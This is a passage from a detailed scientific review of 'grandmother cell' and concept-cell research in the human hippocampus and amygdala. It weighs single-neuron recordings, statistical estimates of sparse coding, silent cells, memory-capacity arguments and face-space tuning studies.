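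These results make it even less plausible that such cells respond to some visual detail. They do little to rule out responses to other people, because most of the additional stimuli were new presentations of people already in the set. With a stricter response threshold, the response to Goldberg would not have counted, and the Winfrey unit would have appeared to respond only to Winfrey.

Some units in the same experiment responded to the researchers themselves. National Geographic's *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues* reports that these units also responded to the researchers' written and spoken names, although the patients had met the researchers only a day or two earlier. Each cell existed before the meeting, so it had either been unused or already represented something else. An unused cell would fit the localist idea that the brain keeps spare neurons for new items, while a cell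 already in use may have gained a second item or lost the first. Nobody had recorded from these cells before the patients met the researchers, so the data can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Do the other effective stimuli go together?

The stimuli that activate a cell are sometimes related, as with Aniston and Kudrow or Skywalker and Yoda, but a few striking examples aren't enough to show that they generally are. People can easily find a connection between any two celebrities after the fact.

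De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, using 99 sessions from 49 patients, who saw about 100 pictures per session. In 24 sessions, the patients rated how closely 10 to 15 of the pictures were related. For the rest, the team scored each pair of famous people or places by how often both names appeared on the same web page, adjusted for how often each name appeared separately.

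With both measures, pairs of pictures that drove the same single unit were more closely associated than pairs in which only one picture did. The effect held when the team compared only pictures within a category, such as actors with other actors, so it was not just a preference for actors over buildings. Visual similarity and familiarity did not explain it either. One hippocampal neuron responded to three of a patient's relatives, but not to every family member, and to two celebrities whom the patient associated with one of those three.

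This study also provides strong evidence that the double responses are not simply sorting errors. Units recorded on the same wire did not tend to respond to associated things, so if the software had merged neighbouring neurons into one unit, that unit should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, the units with double responses tended to respond to related things, which suggests that many of them were single neurons.

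Such neurons were common. Of the 260 single units that responded to at least one picture, 129 responded to more than one. About half therefore failed a test of exclusiveness that used only about 100 pictures, even though the rule for counting a response was strict, again requiring five standard deviations and at least two spikes.

Association is a weak guide to which other pictures will drive a neuron, however. A neuron that responded to one picture had only about a 4% chance of also responding to a closely associated one, compared with about 1% for a weakly associated one. If ten of the other 99 pictures in a session are close associates of an effective picture and 89 are not, an average of 0.4 of the close associates and 0.9 of the others would also drive the neuron, so most of the additional responses would be to weakly associated things. The real proportion of such responses may be lower,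 since web pages don't include private connections, such as a place where the patient once went on holiday. But an experimenter who tested only close associates would probably miss many of a cell's other effective stimuli.

A defender of grandmother cells can explain responses to associates as recall. On this view, the Aniston cell represents only Aniston, and it responds to a picture of Kudrow because the picture reminds the patient of Aniston. De Falco and colleagues use timing to argue against this. Responses in their data began after 253 milliseconds on average, whereas the mean was 409 milliseconds in an earlier experiment where patients were asked to recall a picture from a cue. This makes recall an unlikely explanation for most of the responses. The timing can't rule out recall for any particular neuron, because response times varied widely in both experiments, and a familiar association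 might come to mind faster than a picture that an experimenter asks for.

### Giving a cell a new stimulus

Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, created associations during the recording. They first found units that responded to a person but not to a certain landmark, or to the landmark but not the person. They then made a composite picture of the person in front of the landmark. Fourteen patients learned several such pairs in sessions of about half an hour.

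One hippocampal neuron fired at 13.1 spikes per second to a member of the patient's family and at 3.6 to the Eiffel Tower, which was no more than its baseline. After the patient saw the relative at the tower once, the neuron fired at an average of 7.6 spikes per second to the tower alone. Its average response to other landmarks did not increase. In another patient, a multi-unit that responded to the White House began to respond to the beach volleyball player Kerri Walsh after the patient learned to pair the two.

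Of 613 units, 51 responded to a person or landmark before learning, and 21 of those gained a selective response to the paired picture. Of the other 562 units, which had responded to nothing, only 12 gained a response to any picture, fewer than expected by chance. The new associations appeared in cells that already responded to one member of the pair. This does not rule out dedicated cells for the new pairs, because a sample of a few dozen units per session would be very unlikely to include one.

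These results complicate the question of what else drives a neuron, because the answer can change during an experiment. A correct test would have found the Eiffel Tower ineffective at the start of the session and effective a few minutes later. *Learning of anticipatory responses in single neurons* also reports that when pictures appeared in a fixed order, neurons began to fire in anticipation of their preferred picture after only 11 exposures. An experimenter who did not know about the sequence could mistake the preceding picture for a second effective stimulus. Random ordering, as in the 2005 study, avoids this problem.

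De Falco and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of these new associations become permanent in these cells. They compare the roughly 40% of responsive units that encoded a newly learned pair with the 4% probability of a joint response to long-familiar associates. Part of this gap probably comes from the response criteria, though. Ison and colleagues used a statistical comparison with baseline that accepts fairly small increases. The neuron's new response to the Eiffel Tower was less than two standard deviations above baseline, so it probably wouldn't have counted as a response under the 2005 rule.

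### A rival group finds broader responses

Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), at the Barrow Neurological Institute and Arizona State University, used a similar method and came to the opposite conclusion about how these neurons represent objects. *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* reports recordings from the hippocampus and amygdala while patients viewed pictures and names in a single session. The 432 well-isolated neurons encoded an average of 26% of the objects each, about nine times the 2.8% of pictures that drove the average responsive unit in the 2005 study.

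Medical Xpress' *Visual objects are represented by a distributed network in the human brain* (2015) reports that only one of 1,532 recorded neurons behaved like the cells in the earlier studies. This apparent failure to replicate should be judged against the rarest cells of 2005, which responded to an individual and that individual's name but to no other name. Eight of the 993 units in 2005 were of this kind, so about 12 would be expected among 1,532.

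The design of the new experiment lowers that prediction further, from 12 to about three. In 2005, the team screened about 94 pictures and then showed more views only of the things that had drawn a response. The rival group showed four versions of every concept from the start, so it could cover only about a quarter as many concepts in a session of the same length. When three such neurons are expected, one or none would turn up by chance about 20% of the time, so finding one is weak evidence against the earlier result.

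The difference between 26% and 2.8% is harder to explain. Valdez and colleagues chose a single viewing session because they suspected that repetition makes neurons more selective. According to Medical Xpress, their patients saw each picture six times, while those in earlier studies saw some pictures up to 50 times, so memories of particular images might have tuned the cells. But patients in the 2005 study also saw each picture only six times in a session, and the units were already highly selective during the first screening, which repetition can't easily explain.

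In longer experiments, repetition might make neurons seem more selective than they are. Rey and colleagues showed pictures 25 to 35 times and found that responses weakened over roughly the first 15 showings, then levelled off above baseline. A neuron's weaker responses could therefore fall below a strict threshold while its strongest one stayed above it.

The response threshold is a more likely source of much of the difference. The rival group concluded that many neurons each contribute a small change in firing, and a rule that requires five standard deviations ignores small changes. However, when Waydo and colleagues tried a lower threshold, their estimate of the fraction of effective stimuli only slightly more than doubled, so the ninefold difference probably has other causes as well.

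The groups differ less on whether a responsive neuron also responds to a second stimulus. Valdez and colleagues found that 28% of neurons in the hippocampus encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one, so about 61% of the neurons that encoded any object encoded more than one. The proportion in the amygdala was almost identical. In data from De Falco and colleagues, who belong to the group that discovered the Aniston neuron, the proportion for single units was about 50%.

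## Statistical estimates of how many other things drive such a cell

About half of the responsive single neurons in De Falco and colleagues' sessions responded to only one picture out of about a hundred. That is too few pictures to distinguish a cell with one effective stimulus from a cell with fifty. Pooling data from many cells gives an estimate of how many things they respond to on average. Estimating the number for a typical cell requires further assumptions about how cells differ, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

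### What one cell's responses imply

Waydo and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2006. Their starting point is a single neuron that responds to a fraction *a* of all the things its owner knows. If an experimenter shows *S* random pictures, the chance of exactly *s* responses is

P(s | a) = C(S, s) aˢ (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(*S*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures out of *S*. The experimenter knows *s* and wants *a*, so the formula has to be turned round. Bayes' rule does this: multiply the formula by a prior, which says how likely each value of *a* was before the experiment, and divide by the overall probability of getting *s* responses. Waydo and colleagues used a flat prior, in which every value of *a* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Every count from 0 to *S* is then equally likely too, with probability 1/(*S* + 1), so the result is

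f(a | s) = (S + 1) C(S, s) aˢ (1 − a)^(S − s)

This curve peaks at *s*/*S*, and its mean is (*s* + 1)/(*S* + 2). The table gives the values for 100 pictures.

| Responses out of 100 | Peak of the curve | Mean | *a* is below this with 95% probability | Mean as items out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 98 |
| 1 | 1% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 196 |
| 10 | 10% | 10.8% | 16% | 1,078 |

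The mean estimate for a unit that responded to nothing is still 98 items, almost entirely because of the prior. A flat prior gives hardly any weight to the value of *a* that a grandmother cell would have. With 10,000 known things, the prior probability that *a* is 1/10,000 or less is one in 10,000. Testing a real grandmother cell with 100 pictures that happened to include its item would lower that probability to about one in 20,000.

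Other priors are at least as reasonable. For example, one could assume that *a* is equally likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1%, between 0.1% and 1%, and so on up to 100%. If the cell responds to one of 100 stimuli, the probability that *a* is below 0.1% is about 9% under this prior, compared with 0.5% under the flat prior. A single cell gives so few responses that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of prior.

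### Pooling 1,425 units

Two neurons that both ignore the same 100 pictures give stronger evidence of sparseness than either gives alone. Waydo and colleagues therefore analysed each session as a whole. From the number of units that responded to any picture and the number of pictures that drove any unit, they calculated one curve for *a* per session. They averaged the curves from 34 sessions with 11 patients and 1,425 units. They assumed that all neurons share the same *a* and respond independently of one another.

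With the response threshold at five standard deviations above baseline, the averaged curve peaks at 0.23%, but its long tail towards high values raises the mean to 0.54%. The probability that *a* is below 1.4% is 95%.

A rough count gives nearly the same mean. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, or about 3,700 pairings of a unit with a picture. About 16.4 pictures drove at least one unit, and 4.1% of the pictures, or 3.6, drove at least two. That makes at least 20 responses in 3,700 pairings, or 0.54%. The flat prior now matters much less, since it has about the same effect as one extra response per session, or 0.03 percentage points. (Even this is about three times the *a* of a grandmother cell among 10,000 things.)

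If a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, an *a* of 0.54% means that each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The same percentage of neurons responds to each thing. Waydo and colleagues put the number of neurons in the two medial temporal lobes at about a billion, so a typical picture would activate about 5 million at 0.54%, and a little over 2 million at 0.23%. If each neuron responded to just one of 10,000 things, and the neurons were divided equally among them, a picture would activate only 100,000.

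According to Plaut and McClelland, Bowers considered the figure of 50 to 150 compatible with grandmother cells because all of those stimuli might show the same person. They point out that this misreads *a*, which is the fraction of distinct things a cell responds to, not the fraction of photographs. For a cell that represents one person, *a* is 1/*U*. Even with *a* at 0.2%, the low end of the estimate, *U* could be at most 1/0.002, or 500, and people know far more than 500 things.

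Waydo and colleagues mention a possibility that would make a figure of 500 reasonable. The cells might signal that something is recent or familiar, in which case the relevant universe would be the few hundred things the memory system is currently tracking. A neuron could then respond to only one or a few of them, but it might stand for something else next month, and Bowers was not defending that kind of cell.

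### Why one value does not fit

Under the assumption that all neurons share one *a*, here 0.54%, each unit has a 38% chance of responding to at least one of 88 pictures (1 − 0.9946⁸⁸). About 15.9 units should therefore respond in a session with 42 units, but the actual average was 7.9.

The predicted total number of responses is about right, but the responses come from half as many units as predicted, each responding to about 2.5 pictures instead of 1.3. Waydo and colleagues consider the overall agreement very good, partly because the numbers of units and pictures varied between sessions, but a twofold error seems too large for that description. Lowering *a* doesn't solve the problem. At 0.23%, the predicted number of responsive units falls to 7.7, but the predicted number of effective pictures also falls, to 8.1, half of the 16.4 observed.

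The sessions also differ from one another more than they would by chance if all neurons had the same *a*. Their individual curves peak anywhere from 0.16% to 1.64%, with a mean of 0.51% and a standard deviation of 0.40%, almost four-fifths of the mean. If *a* were the same for all neurons, a typical session would produce about 20 responses, and chance would give the estimates a standard deviation of about a fifth or a quarter of the mean.

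Waydo and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because they showed pictures of things that patients knew well, which may drive more cells than less familiar things, and because their recordings missed silent cells. They also note that some of the unresponsive units may have nothing to do with recognising objects, which would make the estimate too low. When they left out half of the unresponsive units, the mean rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. They think this bias is small, but the figure is an upper bound only if the other two biases outweigh it.

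### A few broad cells and many narrow ones

The obvious fix is to let neurons differ in selectivity. The physicists Collins and Jin did this in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (2006), using figures from the original study of the Aniston neuron. Of the 132 responsive units they describe, 51 responded to exactly one picture. The other 81 responded to an average of 4.1 pictures each, as expected from cells with an *a* of about 4%. But such cells would also produce only about eight units with exactly one response. Collins and Jin attribute the remaining 43 single-response units to a much larger population, about 95% of the neurons, in which each cell responds to roughly one thing in 4,200.

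This calculation seems to contain a mistake. In the original study, 51 units passed the test of invariance, which is not the same as responding to only one picture. The 132 responsive units also come from the testing sessions, which Collins and Jin rightly say would be unsuitable because the researchers chose the pictures in those sessions to drive the cells.

Magyar and Collins repeated the analysis in 2014 with better data, so the argument doesn't depend on the doubtful figure. They used data that Mormann and colleagues had published from screening sessions with an average of 97 pictures. The data show how many units in each region responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on. The table compares the counts for 1,194 hippocampal units with the numbers expected under three models, using the values Magyar and Collins fitted.

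| Pictures that drove the unit | Units found | One *a* for all (0.26%) | 21% with *a* = 1.3%, the rest silent | 6% with *a* = 2.6%, 94% with *a* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 925 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 236 | 90 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 57 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 10 | 18 |

A model with a single value of *a* fits the data badly, predicting twice as many units with one response as there were and almost none with four or more. Adding a group that never responds improves the fit, but the model then predicts too few units with one response and too many with two. A model with two active populations fits well. It also fits the data from the entorhinal cortex, but fits less well in the amygdala and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex.

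In this model, about 6 or 7% of hippocampal units respond to about 260 things out of 10,000. The other units, which Magyar and Collins call ultra-sparse, respond to about 10 out of 10,000. Some of those units contain more than one neuron, and two ultra-sparse neurons sorted as one unit respond twice as often as either would alone. When Magyar and Collins correct for this by assuming that 34% of units are single neurons and the rest are pairs, the estimate for an ultra-sparse neuron drops to 6 things out of 10,000.

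The figure of 50 to 150 is an average over a few cells that respond to hundreds of things and many that respond to about ten, so it describes almost no actual cell. A cell that responds to ten things is not a grandmother cell, but the experiments could hardly have distinguished it from one. Under the model, roughly 104 ultra-sparse units would respond to at least one picture, but only about five of them would respond to a second, so the other 99 would look like grandmother cells.

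### How firm is the figure of ten?

Magyar and Collins warn that the value for the ultra-sparse cells is itself an average, because these cells rarely respond more than once. A single population in which *a* varies smoothly from unit to unit along a gamma curve, a standard skewed distribution with two adjustable values, fits the hippocampal counts about as well as two separate populations, with one fewer value to adjust. Matching the curve to the mean and spread of those counts gives 1,027, 100, 36, 16 and 16 units for the five rows of the table.

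The smooth curve implies that half of all units have an *a* below about 0.013%, or 1.3 things out of 10,000. The same counts therefore fit either a typical hippocampal unit that responds to ten things out of 10,000 or one that responds to about one. They do show that selectivity varies enormously between units and that the average *a* across all units is about 0.26%.

Showing more pictures would help to separate these possibilities. Collins and Jin calculate that with 500 pictures, the broad cells would respond to about 20 each, while most of the ultra-sparse cells would respond to one or none. A graph of the counts would have a clear gap if there are two distinct groups, but not if selectivity varies smoothly across cells. Showing 500 pictures at the usual pace takes nearly three hours.

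False alarms also matter when *a* is this small. Magyar and Collins note that the method works only if chance crossings of the threshold are much rarer than real responses. If spike counts crossed the threshold by chance once in every 2,000 pairings, false alarms would make up half of an apparent *a* of 0.1%. The strict threshold probably keeps the rate lower than that, but the rate is hard to calculate because the cells fire in bursts. Correcting for false alarms would lower the estimate of *a*, so the cells would appear even more selective.

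Researchers can look for a sparse signal without counting threshold crossings. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* compares the distribution of spike counts for words the patient has already seen with the distribution for new words. If a few neurons respond strongly to a few of the old words, the first distribution should contain some extreme values, which raise its skewness and kurtosis much more than its mean. This comparison can show that a sparse code exists, but not how many things each cell responds to.

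### The cells that nobody counted

All of these estimates divide responses by the number of recorded units, so they leave out any neuron that never fires during a session. Waydo and colleagues cite evidence that in one part of the hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a tetrode, a probe made of four wires, but they typically identified one to five units per electrode.

A highly selective cell could easily go uncounted. Ison and Quian Quiroga (2008), in *Selectivity and invariance for visual object perception*, put the resting rate of the Aniston neuron at 0.03 spikes per second. At that rate it would fire about 54 times in a half-hour session without a picture of Aniston, probably too few for sorting software to recognise it as a separate unit. The neuron was counted because researchers showed her picture, and they may have missed similar neurons because they didn't show the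 pictures those neurons respond to.

Magyar and Collins define *K* as the ratio of all neurons within range to those detected. If the silent cells belong to the ultra-sparse population, its true *a* is the measured value divided by *K*. The estimate for the broad cells hardly changes, because nearly all of them respond to something in a session and are therefore counted.

Nobody knows *K* with any precision. Collins and Jin arrive at about 30 by comparing 130 neurons within range with about two detected units, each containing about two neurons. Magyar and Collins mention a factor of up to ten. Waydo and colleagues cite a rat study suggesting that up to two-thirds of the hippocampal cells that researchers can isolate under anaesthesia may be silent while the animal is awake and behaving, which would make *K* about 3.

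It is also uncertain whether silent cells belong in the calculation. Collins and Jin say it would be unreasonable to suppose that these cells have no function. That is fair, but a cell can have a function unrelated to recognising people and places. Some may respond to smells or movements, and others may be damaged or inhibited. Counting those as grandmother cells whose stimulus was not shown would make the population look more selective than it is.

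The same detection bias affects studies that report mostly broad tuning. Collins and Jin applied their model to 14 monkey face cells that an earlier group had tested with 20 faces. The model predicts that even if ultra-sparse cells are the vast majority, they should make up only 15% of the cells that respond to at least one of the 20 faces, or about two out of 14. The earlier group had reported two such cells. With so few cells, from another species, the match could well be luck. But the calculation shows that a sample of mostly broadly tuned cells can come from a region of mostly narrowly tuned ones.

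### From sparseness to concepts

Even an exact value of *a* would not say how many concepts a cell represents, because one picture can bring several concepts to mind. Magyar and Collins express this as

a = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) ÷ total concepts

Suppose a person has a million concepts, a picture activates 20 of them, and a certain cell takes part in representing 30. Each active concept has a 30-in-a-million chance of being one of the cell's 30, so the cell responds to about 20 × 30 ÷ 1,000,000 of all pictures, or 0.06%. This matches the measured value for ultra-sparse neurons, but one active concept per picture and 600 concepts per cell would give the same result, as would 600 active concepts and one per cell, so only the product of the two numbers can be calculated from *a*.

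In a strict local code, with one concept per cell and one concept active at a time, the product is 1. The table gives the product when *a* is 0.06%, for different total numbers of concepts and values of *K*.

| Total concepts | No silent cells (*K* = 1) | *K* = 10 | *K* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 30,000 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 600 | 60 | 20 |

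(A product below 1 would mean that some of the silent cells represent none of these concepts.)

This is why two papers with an author in common reach such different conclusions. In 2006 Collins and Jin had an even lower value for *a*, about 0.023%, and applied a *K* of 30. They concluded that the ultra-sparse cells could cover 100,000 or more categories with one category per cell, and that the data agreed strongly with grandmother cells. In 2014 Magyar and Collins illustrated their result with a million concepts, which gave a product of about 600, and concluded that *a* is much too large for a local code. They discussed silent cells but left the correction for them out of this calculation because *K* is so uncertain.

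The 2014 conclusion is safer for the strict code, because with a million concepts even a *K* of 30 leaves a product of 20. But this depends on a total of one million concepts, which includes individual memories. If the cells represent only people, places and familiar objects, the total may be nearer 10,000 or 30,000, and a *K* of 6 to 18 would reduce the product to 1.

If the cells do represent memories, the product could be large for a different reason. Collins and Jin suggest that a picture might weakly activate every memory that contains the person shown, with one cell or group of cells for each memory. *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (2023) offers some support, reporting recordings from 30 participants in which hippocampal neurons responded to the combination of elements in one episode rather than to any particular element. A cell for the memory of watching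 *Friends* with a sister might respond to Aniston, to Kudrow and to the sister. It would then represent three items if the items counted are people, but only one if they are episodes.

### Was the Aniston neuron too easy to find?

Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues, who found these cells, accept in *Sparse but not ‘Grandmother-cell’ coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008) that the cells could in principle be grandmother cells, but they consider this unlikely.

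Ison and Quian Quiroga note that researchers can record from up to about 100 neurons at once, out of about a billion in the medial temporal lobe. If only one neuron in the brain responded to Aniston, the chance of recording from it would be about one in ten million. Since researchers did find such a neuron, there must be many. This rules out a single cell per person but not Lettvin's version, in which thousands of duplicate cells represent the same thing.

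The greater problem for the idea of duplicate cells is that responsive cells are so easy to find. If each cell represented one of 10,000 things, 90 random pictures should activate about 0.9% of cells, however many copies of each cell there were. In the 2005 study, 13% of units responded. Later studies found similar proportions, with 12.6% of 635 neurons responding in *Learning of anticipatory responses in single neurons* and 16% of 4,917 units in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*.

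Studies must use comparable criteria for a response, though. In *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, between 45% and 56% of neurons in three regions counted as selective. A neuron qualified if it responded significantly more to one picture than to the others in the study, which gives little information about how strongly it responded or what else might drive it.

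Comparing 13% with 0.9% also exaggerates the problem for grandmother cells, because the 13% includes the broad cells. Hardly any defenders of localist codes claim that every neuron is a grandmother cell, and Collins and Jin argue that grandmother cells need input from a population with a distributed code. In the two-population model of the hippocampus, about 9% of the ultra-sparse units respond to one of 97 pictures. Correcting for multi-units lowers this to a little under 6% for single ultra-sparse neurons. A grandmother cell for one of 10,000 things would have about a 1% chance of responding to one of those pictures, so the gap is roughly sixfold.

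Defenders can try to close this gap in three ways. One is that researchers chose many of the pictures to suit the patient. This helps with the earlier studies, but less with the one that found 16%, where the pictures showed ten objects from each of ten categories. Favourite celebrities can't easily explain that result. (Cells for whole categories might explain some of it, because a cell for birds would respond to any of ten pictures.)

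Another reply is that the brain may give more cells to things that matter. Suppose all 97 pictures come from the 1,000 things most important to a patient, and half of the cells represent those things. The chance that a given cell responds is then about 0.5 × 97/1,000, or 4.9%, close to the observed figure. This requires only a moderately unequal allotment, and Collins and Jin think familiar people would need more neurons anyway because they have more information attached to them. But nobody has measured the allotment independently, so a defender can choose whatever degree of inequality fits.

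Silent cells alone would close the gap if *K* were 6, which is within the range of the estimates. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* makes the related point that any unit the researchers detected but found unresponsive might have turned out to be a concept cell if its preferred concept had been in the set.

The discovery argument therefore counts strongly against a brain in which every neuron in the region represents one of 10,000 things, with an equal share of cells for each, but only weakly against one in which most neurons are silent and familiar things get more cells. With a million things to represent, though, the gap grows to about 600-fold, and no published estimate of *K* comes near that. Defenders would then have to add that each picture activates many memories at once, or that the pictures came from a very small, heavily represented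 part of what the patient knows.

### Could a brain afford one cell per memory?

Estimates of capacity are another way to judge which code is plausible. The classic objection to a localist code is that it wastes neurons, since *N* neurons can represent only *N* things. Collins and Jin answer that capacity per neuron is the wrong measure for a memory system, because the brain stores memories in synapses, the connections between neurons.

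By one estimate, a synapse holds about one usable bit of information and a neuron has about 10,000 synapses. If a person remembers 5,000 people with 10,000 bits about each, the memories need 50 million synapses, and therefore about 5,000 neurons, under any code. Using a separate neuron for each person would then require no extra neurons. If the memories were sparser, say a few hundred bits each, sharing neurons between them would reduce the number needed.

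Collins and Jin compare two artificial memories. Hopfield's distributed network has 1,000 neurons and nearly a million connections, and each memory contains 216 bits. The connections could in theory hold about 4,500 memories, but recall gets noticeably worse at around 250 because the memories interfere with one another. A localist design by Baum, Moody and Wilczek gives each memory its own neuron with 2,000 connections. With 500 extra neurons and about a million connections, it stores 500 memories and completes partial patterns just as the distributed network does. A localist memory can therefore be efficient, although the comparison uses only one distributed design, which Collins and Jin say could be improved.

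Distributed codes also have more than enough capacity for 30,000 recognisable objects. The storage formula that Rolls and Tovee used, with 10,000 connections per neuron and *k* at 0.25, gives about 89,000 patterns for an *a* of 0.54% and about 560,000 for an *a* of 0.06%. Each neuron would take part in nearly 500 patterns in the first case and more than 300 in the second. A network could therefore be as sparse as the ultra-sparse cells appear to be and still be thoroughly distributed.

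More recently, Cao has disputed how far this kind of storage can grow. *The Combinatorial Capacity and Robustness of Hierarchical Concept Coding* offers a proof that the capacity of a uniform sparse code grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and that memories interfere catastrophically once that capacity is exceeded. Dividing the neurons hierarchically into groups makes the capacity grow exponentially. The code is then dense within a group but sparse across the whole network, and Cao compares it to the connections in CA3, a part of the hippocampus where nearby cells are more likely to be connected.

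A proof of how much a network could store doesn't show which code the hippocampus uses. But if the hippocampus does work this way, the statistical estimates have a problem, because they treat pictures as independent draws. A cell in such a network would presumably respond to many of the concepts its group represents and to very little else. It might respond only once in a session of unrelated pictures, and so look exclusive, but respond repeatedly in a session devoted to its group's concepts.

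## Recordings from patients with broader stimulus sets, films and changing contexts

Sessions with many similar stimuli can reveal that a neuron responds to related things, which a set of unrelated pictures tends to miss. They also let an experimenter predict the neuron's response to a new picture and then test the prediction by showing it.

The predicted response to an untested stimulus depends on how these neurons work. A neuron might respond to a short list of items, typically one person and perhaps a few things that the patient associates with that person, firing about equally to each and not at all to anything else. Alternatively, its firing might peak at a preferred point in some space and fall off gradually with distance, as a V1 neuron's firing falls off when an edge rotates away from the neuron's preferred angle. This could be a space of meaning, where two comic actresses lie close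 together, or a space of appearance, where an actress lies close to any stranger with similar hair and a similar face.

| New picture shown to an "Aniston" neuron | List of items | Tuning to meaning | Tuning to appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another photograph of Aniston | Full response | Full response | Full or nearly full |
| A co-star who looks different | Full if on the list, otherwise none | Partial | Little or none |
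| A stranger who looks like Aniston | None | Little or none | Partial to full |
| A bridge | None, unless on the list | None | None |

How sharply a neuron responds doesn't determine how predictable its responses are. A neuron could fire at full strength to every face in one region of the space and to no face outside it, and an experimenter who knew the region could still predict these all-or-none responses.

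### Does a neuron respond equally to everything that drives it?

Studies usually show each picture six times, which makes it hard to tell a strong response from a slightly weaker one. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, used 30 showings. They recorded 450 units from the hippocampus and amygdala of six patients. After a screening session, they chose three to five people or things and presented each as three pictures, a written name and a spoken name. Thirty-five units responded, seven of them to more than one identity.

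One hippocampal unit's firing rate rose from about 4 to about 14 spikes per second in response to pictures of the actor Jackie Chan and to his written and spoken name. Most units responded like this, firing near their maximum rate to the stimuli that drove them and at baseline to the rest. When two pictures of the same person both drove a unit, the strength of its responses differed significantly in only 20% of cases. Responses to pictures and names differed more often, in 35% of cases for written names and 37% for spoken names.

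Even thirty showings can be too few to detect modest differences. The Jackie Chan unit's response had a standard deviation of 5.7 spikes per second. If that is the variation between showings, a test at the 5% level would detect a difference between two pictures 80% of the time only if the difference were at least about 4 spikes per second, or 40% of the response above baseline. The test would miss a 20% difference about 70% of the time.

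The choice of stimuli limits the result more. Three pictures of Jackie Chan have the same meaning, so they can't show how a neuron's response varies with meaning. Only the other identities in the session, at most four, could do that. If a neuron responds partially to 1% of all the things a patient knows, there is a 96% chance that four random items will include none of them. The neuron would then seem all-or-none even if its tuning were smooth.

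A comparison with an older data set from the same group partly makes up for this. That data set included pairs of pictures that showed different things but activated the same unit. The two responses differed significantly in strength in 14% of pairs, no more often than for two pictures of one person. If a neuron's firing fell off with distance from the stimulus that drives it most, one picture should usually have produced a weaker response than the other. But both pictures had to pass a strict threshold to enter the comparison, which removes many of the weak responses that graded tuning predicts.

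### Neurons that respond to a region of face space

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, sampled one class of stimuli much more densely. Twelve patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, while the team recorded from the amygdala and hippocampus. Of the 1,577 neurons that fired often enough to analyse, 155 responded selectively to particular people. Fifty-three responded to one celebrity and 102 to several, with an average of 2.5.

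To find out what the celebrities that activated a neuron had in common, the team ran the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognise faces. They used the network's activity to make a two-dimensional map on which similar-looking faces lie close together. They then plotted each neuron's firing on the map, smoothed it, and looked for regions where the neuron fired more than in 1,000 versions of the map with its responses shuffled. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the celebrities that activated the neuron lay in one region. The network had no information about who these people were, so the map reflects only their appearance.

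The team also tested the regions on new faces. They recorded from some of the same neurons while patients viewed 144 photographs of strangers, mostly twins and other relatives. For 26 neurons, some of the strangers' faces fell inside the region that the team had defined using the celebrity photographs. As predicted, these faces produced more firing on average than those outside it.

This is the kind of test that extrapolation needs, but the effect was modest. The reported statistics imply that the average difference was about half its standard deviation across neurons. If the differences follow a bell curve, the prediction got the direction right for about 70% of the neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that appearance affects how some of these cells respond, but the effect is far too weak to predict which strangers will drive a given cell.

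Quian Quiroga, who led the original study of the Aniston neuron, is unconvinced. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) object that each photograph appeared only once and that the criterion for a response was weak, so many of the responses could be false positives. The numbers largely support this objection. A neuron first had to pass a test that 5% of neurons, or about 79 of the 1,577, would pass by chance. It then needed at least one celebrity whose photographs raised its firing two standard deviations above its average for all 50. With 50 celebrities and normally distributed responses, about two-thirds of neurons would meet that condition by chance. Between a third and a half of the 155 identity neurons could therefore be false positives.

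Their other objections seem weaker. They argue that a delay of 438 milliseconds is too long for visual processing, but that was the delay for neurons that responded to a single celebrity. The neurons with regions responded after 264 milliseconds. They also suggest that relationships between the people, not their looks, might explain the regions. The patients' ratings of looks and relationships did correlate, at 0.40. But the patients knew nothing about the strangers, and the team also found regions with computer-generated faces, which don't show real people.

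Cao and colleagues also excluded every neuron that averaged 0.15 spikes per second or less, so their analysis could miss grandmother cells. Even if ten of the 500 photographs had shown Aniston, the Aniston neuron would have averaged only about 0.09 spikes per second over the session and been excluded.

### From faces to objects

The same laboratory extended the method to objects in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 3,173 neurons from four experiments. In the first, patients saw 500 pictures from 50 categories, and 89 of 874 neurons responded to pictures within a region of a map of object appearance. A region contained on average about 22 pictures from five or six categories. The procedure would label about 44 neurons by chance, so perhaps half of the 89 are false positives.

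A region can show that a neuron's label is wrong. One neuron responded to pictures of chairs and would normally be called a "chair cell". It also responded to a picture labelled "apple", but not to other apples. That picture showed apples in an indoor scene, and it lay among the chairs on the map. The neuron was presumably responding to something about the look of furnished rooms, and a test with one picture per category would almost certainly have missed this.

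Predictions were less successful for new objects than for new faces. The team could test 22 neurons on a second collection of pictures, and the difference between pictures inside and outside the region was barely significant (p = 0.04). The test was one-sided, which is reasonable because the team had predicted the direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

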